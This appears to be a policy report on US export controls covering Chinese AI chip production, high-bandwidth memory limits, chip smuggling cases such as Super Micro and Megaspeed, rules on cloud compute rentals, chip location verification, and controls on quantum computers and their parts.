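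The rule largely exempts shipments from countries with their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Allen pointed out that it still applies when a Japanese company ships from another country, as Tokyo Electron does from Malaysia.

The same rule restricted high-bandwidth memory for the first time. A memory stack needs a license for export to China if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack of HBM2E, a generation several years old in 2024, moves about 460 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimeters, so its ratio is about 4.2. BIS wrote that every high-bandwidth stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS divided bandwidth by area so that companies could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

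License applications for Chinese companies face a presumption of denial, while those for foreign companies with plants in China get a presumption of approval. The limit applies only to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer mounts the memory beside a processor, the rules for AI chips apply instead. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the H200 therefore contains memory that Huawei could not legally import for its own chips.

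BIS clarified that a license key for design software falls under the same controls as the program it unlocks. A supplier may therefore need government permission to renew a Chinese customer's subscription, even if the customer installed the program years earlier.

### How the delay helped China stockpile

BIS moved quickly in October 2022 to prevent stockpiling, but it was slow in 2024. In the discussion *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Jordan Schneider gave the December rule no more than a C+ and called its late release "deeply harmful". Allen agreed about the timing. He said BIS managed only one update a year because it had to negotiate with other departments, American companies and allied governments, while Chinese buyers looked for gaps continuously.

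Epoch's figures support the complaint, showing that Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in the last few months before the rule. An Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before manufacturing losses. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025, so the delay gave China enough memory for well over a year of production at that rate.

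Schneider said the United States could have threatened huge fines against any company that uses American technology, without needing Japanese or Dutch consent. Allen disagreed, saying the controls had to be multilateral because foreign suppliers would otherwise replace American ones. The US government compromised by using its legal reach over most countries but exempting the allies whose machines China needs most.

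### Repairs and the MATCH Act

BIS had made no substantive update to the tool controls by June 2026, when ChinaTalk reviewed them. The largest remaining gap was servicing. Lithography and etching machines need constant maintenance and new parts, and ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese factories to do this work. American toolmakers are not allowed to do the same at advanced plants.

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to make allied rules as strict as American ones. It would ban sales of immersion lithography machines anywhere in China and write into law restrictions on five companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States imposed its own on their companies. Senator Scott's approval on December 3 cleared this bill for the defense package too. Eastland reports that negotiators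 softened the ban on servicing restricted tools, so that companies would instead need US permission to repair them.

Some experts quoted by ChinaTalk think China's advanced chipmaking machines would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly, and a Beijing company may be able to replace the lasers that wear out in lithography machines. Parts would be a bigger problem than labor, and nobody seems to know how many of them Chinese suppliers could make.

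The allies object to having controls imposed on them, as well as to the cost. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and Dutch minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands "cannot accept" the law. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, quotes EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič as saying that allies should agree on export controls, not have them imposed. When EU officials complained to the White House, it replied that the bill was Congress's idea.

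### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei does not publish production figures, so outsiders estimate them from its supplies. Epoch added up the memory available to Huawei from each source and worked out how many chips that memory could support. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, the same number Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report.

Epoch converts each chip model to H100-equivalents by dividing its processing speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 about 1,979 trillion, so one Ascend 950 counts as roughly half an H100. The last column below divides Epoch's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents among the chips by the same method.

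| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so the total in H200-equivalents is the same on this measure. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's share is at most 6% across the uncertainty range.

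The true figure may well be lower. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, while Epoch's method gives it nearly 80%. Using the DeepSeek number would lower the total to about 800,000. The supply of Chinese memory is also in doubt. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published in late November, found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. If CXMT and its smaller rival XMC supplied almost none this year, the total would fall by another 120,000.

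Other Chinese designers also add to the national total. Cambricon, for example, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Epoch estimates Huawei's share of domestic AI computing power at about 80%, which implies a national total of around 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The estimate that Khawam used in March implies a much lower national total of about 450,000. The foreign memory may explain the difference, because Huawei's total falls to about 500,000 without the chips that use it.

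### Why memory is the bottleneck

SMIC can probably make far more processors than Huawei has memory for. SemiAnalysis' 2025 *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or below in 2026. The number of working chips depends on defects, which ruin large pieces of silicon more often than small ones. SMIC's yields are not public, but Epoch gives an example in which 70% of small phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 35% of the processor pieces made for the Ascend 950 would work, compared with 18% of the larger ones made for the 910C. Epoch thinks this is why Huawei made the pieces smaller.

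Each Ascend 950 needs two of these pieces, and a wafer would provide about 50 working ones. Huawei could make all 1.07 million of its Ascend 950s from about 3,500 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Phone chips and Cambricon's processors compete for the rest, but even if yields were half as high, Huawei would need only 12% of that capacity.

Memory is much scarcer. Only 20–30% of CXMT's newest high-bandwidth memory stacks work properly, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei has adapted by building two versions of the same chip. The 950PR has slower memory and handles the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, where calculation matters most. Huawei saves its fast memory for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer. In September 2026 The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip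 reign* reported that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce.

The foreign stockpile will probably run out in 2026. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory this year as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and that Nvidia's chips deliver 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times the total computing power that Huawei can get from chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. By 2028 the memory gap should narrow to 11 times, while the gap in computing power per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead.

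Lithography matters more as memory becomes less scarce. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the process that Nvidia's supplier TSMC uses for its newest chips. Epoch does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking processors, but will not do this in an Ascend chip until 2030. US controls do not cover most of the bonding tools it needs.

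Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 assumes an 18-fold increase in the number of wafers China uses for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Sacks and others argue that controls drive China to make the technology it can no longer buy. BIS's own December 2024 rule contains evidence for this, describing how China has responded to the tool restrictions by building more factories and funding research and domestic toolmakers.

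Orders have also moved to domestic suppliers. The research firm TrendForce forecast that these suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data center in Inner Mongolia, half as many as Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. Such customers find faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them, which makes the next order easier. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, presents Huawei's decision to bring forward its next chip by three quarters as part of a broad advance under US pressure, though the chip is not yet on sale.

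CXMT would probably have become rich without any export controls, so its profits are weaker evidence of the controls' effect than they seem. The company earned 132 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, and is building more factories. But memory prices have soared worldwide, and CXMT's filings list no high-bandwidth memory project.

The main objection is that China wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. BIS says that Chinese leaders had pursued an independent chip industry "for decades", and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds technological self-reliance among the national priorities in the five-year plan that began in 2016. American sales would not necessarily end the policy either. Wei Shaojun, of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said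 in January China's determination to innovate independently would be "unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia chips. Beijing has since held back imports itself, so some of Huawei's new orders result from Chinese policy.

A ban on chip sales gives Huawei customers, while a ban on tools and memory limits what it can make for them. The argument about self-sufficiency is therefore strongest against a policy that blocks chips but leaves those inputs available, which is roughly what the United States did with memory until December 2024. Huawei now has more customers than it can supply, and Epoch concludes that the controls have made competing with Nvidia harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei.

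According to earlier research cited by Jin and colleagues, controls "appear to have spurred" Chinese substitution. Their own results concern open AI models and show only associations. A better test would compare production steps, which governments restricted at different times or not at all. If Chinese toolmakers' output grew faster after a restriction than before it, and faster than in unrestricted steps such as wafer bonding, the restriction probably helped them. The test should count machines rather than market share. If a factory buys ten foreign machines and one Chinese machine a year and then loses access to the foreign ones, the Chinese share rises from 9% to 100% without any increase in Chinese production.

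High-bandwidth memory may be the best case to study, because the ban has a clear date, December 2024, and China made very little before it. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Comparing the actual increase with CXMT's plans from before the ban would help show how much the ban sped it up. Rising demand for AI would explain part of any difference, so researchers would also need to compare CXMT with memory makers outside China.

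## Smuggled chips and rented computing

Chinese companies can use restricted American chips without an export license by buying smuggled chips or by renting time on chips in foreign data centers. Renting was largely lawful until November 2026. According to the most thorough estimate, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though the share could be from a fifth to more than half. Rentals may have provided a similar amount. The United States now restricts both, but it has few ways to check where exported chips are or who is using them.

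### The Super Micro case

Smugglers need a buyer in a country where the sale looks ordinary. Until November 2026, exporters could send AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a license, unless they knew the chips were for a Chinese company or a banned use. A company there could order servers in its own name and pass them to brokers, who shipped them to China. Dealers in China can sell the chips openly, since Chinese law does not forbid it.

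The biggest prosecution concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names the defendants as Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, who managed sales staff or operations in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside contractor. Prosecutors allege that from 2024 the three arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian firm, knowing they would go on to China. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, many servers allegedly went from American assembly plants to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian firm, and finally to China through brokers, in unmarked boxes.

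AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it is cooperating with investigators.

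Not all of the $2.5 billion is known to have reached China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only about $510 million of servers there, although they also say that most of the firm's orders went to China.

### How much smuggling there is

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is the median estimate and was roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time. Epoch AI estimated the flow twice, once from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from the market for smuggled chips in China.

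The first estimate starts with alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusts this figure down because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then up to account for undetected smuggling. The median assumption is that journalists and investigators detect 25% of smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

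The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Suppose half of the alleged chips, or 141,000, reached China. If investigators detect 25% of smuggling, the true total is 564,000. At 80% it is about 176,000, and at 10% it is 1.4 million. The list of cases is also lopsided, with Super Micro and the Singapore company Megaspeed accounting for nearly 90% of it.

The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) used this method for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended its work to 2025. Reporters have found up to about 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, but a typical dealer might sell anywhere from a few hundred to several thousand chips a year.

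| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, from dealers | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Zakaria, from dealers | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from alleged cases | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

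The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The later ones use parts of the CNAS method, and some chips probably appear in both the alleged cases and the dealers' sales.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap if shippers hid the destination in Malaysia and importers declared the servers honestly in China. The records do not show which chips the servers contained.

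Smuggling also seems to increase when the controls tighten. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled from 2024 to 2025, partly because the United States blocked the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in the three months before Washington reversed the decision.

### Megaspeed

US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a company that rents out computing power, over possible smuggling since 2024. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces the company to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, which set up a Singapore unit in 2023. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and become the largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

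Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling largely because Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but their absence from the inspected sites does not prove it, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

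If Megaspeed only rented chips to Chinese companies, it was probably acting lawfully for most of this period. It had at least one such Chinese connection, a financial arrangement between its Malaysian subsidiary and a Singapore firm owned by Alibaba. On November 23, 2026, BIS put both firms on the Entity List, along with Megaspeed and four other affiliates. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* quotes the filing's reference to a "significant risk" of diversion, which is weaker than a finding that diversion occurred.

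Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. BIS took another 17 months to list Megaspeed, and Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly criticized the delay before it did. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) adds that BIS had not put anyone on the Entity List since October 2025.

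### Renting chips abroad

Other Chinese companies rented chips openly. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Neither company could have bought these chips for use in China.

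In March 2025, engineers from China flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data instead of sending it over the internet, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). They planned to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much US computing power China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, puts the total at about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1 million.

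Washington had some reasons to tolerate these rentals. They gave the United States leverage that it could save for a crisis, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. Tan adds that US intelligence agencies can legally collect information about foreign customers from American cloud providers. That benefit was probably small, since Chinese companies seem to have preferred data centers outside the United States for this reason. A ban on selling a chip also achieves much less if the buyer can rent the same chip in Malaysia.

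### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to limit smuggling and rentals through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies whose companies could avoid this requirement, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. License applications for embargoed countries such as China faced a presumption of denial.

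Most other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, received a quota. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts it at 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota by adopting similar controls. A single customer could also import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Cloud companies with US government approval could build beyond the quotas if they kept at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries.

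The quotas would have left fewer chips in Southeast Asia to smuggle or rent out. By late 2025, Megaspeed alone had imported nearly three times as many chips as the number of H100s one country could have imported over three years under its quota.

But the rule also affected many buyers with no connection to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) objected that it imposed quotas on "mainstream computing products" regardless of how customers used them. The Trump administration preferred to sell American technology widely, so that other countries would depend on it. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not replace the rule for 18 months.

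Prosecutors' evidence suggests the rule worried smugglers. When the Biden administration announced it, Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at the Southeast Asian firm, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" About a fifth of the alleged Super Micro shipments, by value, went out in the few weeks before the deadline.

### The November 2026 rule

Under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a foreign data center's suppliers and operator need a license if the data center gives companies from China and other embargoed countries access to chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 B200s would also exceed it.

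| Computing power | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, if B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| All chips available to xAI at the end of 2025 | 10.4 billion | 870 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure of roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents for the American developer xAI. A frontier training run on a third of those chips would use about 290 times the limit. Current clusters can be larger still. Tan says even INF Tech's chips were enough only to fine-tune a frontier model, and orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

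A limit this low makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals. It applies to all the covered customers of a data center together, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would exceed it. The rule also counts "linked data centers" together if they share computing resources and workloads over a physical or digital connection. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and run separate jobs on them. If it secretly used all the chips for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but the providers might not know.

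Chip sellers must find out whether anyone based in an embargoed country owns or controls a data center's customers, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to a customer with no Chinese owner if it trains, helps to train or supplies AI models for a Chinese company.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. It could help companies like ByteDance and Alibaba if they use the chips only for this purpose and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The limit on use will be hard to enforce because the same chips can train a language model, and cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

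Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS will decide case by case. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule does not specify what happens to a data center whose application is still pending on that date.

Some of these rentals may have been illegal, according to BIS. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says that this phrase always covered data centers where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power, and it has invited violators to come forward. BIS would have trouble defending that position against companies that relied on its earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export.

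The rule adds five countries to the license list, including Malaysia and Singapore. American-owned recipients there are exempt only if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, but WilmerHale notes that the American companies are still subject to the 12 million TPP limit.

Data centers inside the United States remain a gap in the controls, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export. A Chinese company that loses access to rented servers in Malaysia could in principle rent the same type of chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals both abroad and in the United States, but it has passed only the House.

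### Universities and safety researchers

Chinese universities have rented American chips too, sometimes in very small amounts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* reports that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on Amazon servers with A100s and H100s. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that would rent one eight-chip server for about seven weeks. A server with eight H100s uses about 1% of the new limit.

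It is unclear whether the rule covers Chinese universities. Law firms mostly describe it as applying to "companies", though Holland & Knight also uses the broader word "entities". Neither Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) nor the analyses in The Legal 500 and the National Law Review discuss universities or AI safety research. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so researchers can still ask it to clarify the rule's scope.

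If universities do count, a laboratory in Beijing could rent a server in Singapore without triggering the limit by itself, but the server would add to the data center's total. A provider close to the limit would have a reason to refuse the laboratory and keep the capacity for a bigger customer. Even a provider well below the limit might decide that a $28,000 contract was not worth the paperwork. These are predictions, since the rule has been in force for only about two weeks.

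Outside China, the ownership test depends on the institution, not the researcher's citizenship, so a Chinese doctoral student in London can use chips that a British university rents. Deemed-export rules, by contrast, depend on the person's nationality. Joint projects carry more risk, because if the British university helps a Chinese company train a model, even to make it safer, the university's rented computing could count toward the limit. Testing a finished Chinese model for dangerous behavior seems less likely to count, because it involves neither training nor supplying a model, but BIS has not confirmed this.

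An exemption for academic research would carry its own risk. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

### Tracking chips after export

BIS has few resources to enforce any of this. Tan cites government audits that found it overstretched by hardware exports alone, without also having to monitor who rents computing power. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after they leave the country (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

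Location checks could help detect smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a request to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays can also slow a reply, and a chip that does not reply may be switched off.

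IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a Georgetown University study from September 2026, is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that they have serious shortcomings and need physical inspections to back them up.

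The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. It is one of three chip bills congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defense bill. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose electronic checks, but periodic audits would also satisfy the law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that a company expecting an audit can move the evidence first. The criticism is sound because the bill does not require surprise visits.

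The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced it would require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are.

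Location tracking would do little about rentals, because a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia without the chip leaving its reported location. To enforce the limit on rentals, BIS needs accurate customer records from data centers around the world, but the companies that supply those records earn money from the customers.

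## Quantum computers and the researchers who build them

Since September 2024, American companies have needed a government license to export advanced quantum computers, their main parts and the know-how to build them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the thresholds for complete machines above what existing ones could do, and two of the best computers announced since then are not covered. The controls on parts probably matter more. They have disrupted Chinese laboratories but also given Chinese suppliers new customers. In an unusual exception, BIS lets Chinese, Russian and Iranian citizens work with controlled quantum technology in the United States without individual licenses, as long as their employers report it.

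### The limits for complete machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) assesses quantum computers by how many working qubits they have and how often errors occur when two qubits interact.

A quantum program is a series of gates, which are basic operations on one or two qubits. The controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate flips one qubit only if another is 1. Gates like this let qubits affect each other, and they usually fail more often than gates on a single qubit. The rule uses the C-NOT error, which is the average error rate of C-NOT gates between neighboring qubits. At an error rate of 0.1%, a program with 1,000 C-NOT gates runs all of them without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 0.01% it does so about 90% of the time, and at 0.6%, 0.2% of the time.

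| Working qubits | The rule covers the machine if its C-NOT error is at most | Roughly one mistake in |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 34 | Never covered | – |
| 34–99 | 0.01% | 10,000 gates |
| 100–199 | 0.1% | 1,000 gates |
| 200–349 | 0.2% | 500 gates |
| 350–499 | 0.3% | 333 gates |
| 500–699 | 0.4% | 250 gates |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% | 200 gates |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% | 167 gates |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate | – |

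Larger machines fall under the rule at higher error rates because they can use their extra qubits to correct errors. Error correction spreads the information of one "logical" qubit across many physical ones, so the machine can detect and repair an error in any of them. This works only if the physical qubits are reliable enough. According to BIS, the error rate a machine can tolerate rises with its size and levels off at about 1% once it has around 2,000 qubits.

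Quantinuum's Helios computer, launched in November 2025, shows how the test works. It has 98 qubits, and Quantinuum reports that its two-qubit gates fail about 0.079% of the time. The rule covers a machine of this size only if that error rate is 0.01% or lower. Helios's rate is about eight times that limit, so Quantinuum needs no license for the complete machine under this test. If Helios had two more qubits and the same error rate, the rule would apply, because the limit for a 100-qubit machine is 0.1%.

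Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits and an average two-qubit error of about 0.33%, which is too high for BIS's export rule to cover. China's Zuchongzhi 3.0 has the same number of qubits and a similar error rate, so BIS was not withholding machines much better than China's own. BIS aimed the rule at what it called a "near-term generation" of computers, which it expected to pass the limits soon.

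Because the error limits in the table change in sharp steps, companies could redesign their quantum computers to avoid the controls, as Nvidia did with its AI chips. A company with a 100-qubit machine could disable one qubit and sell it as a 99-qubit machine, which is controlled only if it meets an error limit ten times stricter, and the buyer would lose little. BIS could remove most of this incentive by letting the error limit rise smoothly with the number of qubits.

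Many companies rent out time on their quantum computers over the internet, so a customer may not need to import one. The National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here — and So Are Compliance Risks for Government Contractors* (2026) advises companies to check whether such services transfer controlled technology across borders. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing would probably not help here, because it sets its limit in TPP, a measure designed for conventional chips.

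### Do the limits fit every kind of quantum computer?

Critics say the limits suit superconducting machines but work poorly for photonic ones. A superconducting qubit is a circuit fixed on a chip, so anyone with the design can count the qubits. A photonic computer makes its qubits from particles of light and destroys them when it measures them, so it has no fixed set of qubits to count.

BIS considered photonic machines. The rule covers computers that generate and discard their qubits while running, and it lists photonic qubit chips among the controlled parts, but it gives no worked method for counting such qubits. Suppose a machine produces 30 photons at a time, a million times a second, and links each group to the next. If only the photons present at one moment count, the machine has 30 qubits and is exempt, but if all the linked photons in a calculation count, it easily passes 2,000 and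 needs a license whatever its error rate.

The error test is also hard to apply. Photonic gates often fail because a photon is lost, and the machine can usually detect the loss and allow for it. A company that counts these losses as gate errors could report an error rate many times higher than one that leaves them out. The critics are right that two honest exporters could classify the same photonic machine differently.

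Some quantum computers hold their qubits in individual atoms, and researchers can trap thousands of atoms at once. A machine with full control of 2,000 atoms would need a license even if one gate in ten failed, an error rate that would make it almost useless. The rule exempts quantum annealers, specialized machines that search for good solutions to optimization problems, even though D-Wave sells annealers with more than 4,000 qubits. The exemption is sensible because annealers cannot run the general programs that worry governments most.

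### Refrigerators, amplifiers and pure silicon

Controls on parts, unlike limits on finished machines, can slow a rival that designs its own computers. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, regards parts as the most effective target. According to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), the institute singled out dilution refrigerators, enriched silicon and control electronics because relatively few companies, mostly in allied countries, make them.

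Superconducting processors typically work at 0.02 kelvin or below, within a fiftieth of a degree of absolute zero. A dilution refrigerator reaches this temperature by mixing two forms of helium. The rule covers machines that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. Six hundred microwatts is a hundred-thousandth of the power a 60-watt light bulb uses, but removing even that much heat is difficult so close to absolute zero.

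| Part or material | Purpose | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cooling system | Keeps the processor cold | At least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin or below, for more than 48 hours |
| Pulse-tube cooler | Does the first stage of the cooling | Two-stage models that stay below 4 kelvin and remove at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 kelvin |
| Parametric amplifier | Strengthens the faint signal from a qubit | Models for use below 1 kelvin, at 2–15 gigahertz, that add almost no noise |
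| Cold control chip | Operates the qubits from inside the refrigerator | Chips designed to run at 4.5 kelvin or below |
| Cold wafer prober | Tests qubit devices quickly at low temperature | Models that meet listed specifications |
| Silicon and germanium | Hold qubits based on the spin of a particle | Material enriched beyond a set level in isotopes with no nuclear spin |

BIS chose a limit on cooling power because laboratories tend to use small refrigerators for basic research and large ones for building bigger computers. It conceded that the distinction "is not clear-cut". A Chinese physics department that is not on the Entity List can still buy a refrigerator below the limit without a license under this entry.

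Control chips that work inside the refrigerator would remove much of the wiring problem that makes larger quantum computers hard to build. Ordinary electronics do not work at such low temperatures and would heat the qubits if they did, so engineers keep the electronics outside the coldest part and run cables in. Each additional qubit needs more cable, which takes up space and slows the machine down.

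Some designs store a qubit in the spin of an electron in silicon. About 5% of the atoms in natural silicon are silicon-29, whose nuclear spin disturbs the qubit. Producers can remove most of these atoms. The enriched material looks like ordinary silicon, but sellers already supply certificates listing its isotopes, so officials can check a shipment against the export-control limit.

The software controls apply to programs specially designed for developing or producing the listed components, such as qubit chips, amplifiers and control equipment. They do not list quantum algorithms, the programs that users run on a finished computer. The know-how controls likewise mainly cover how to develop and make the components.

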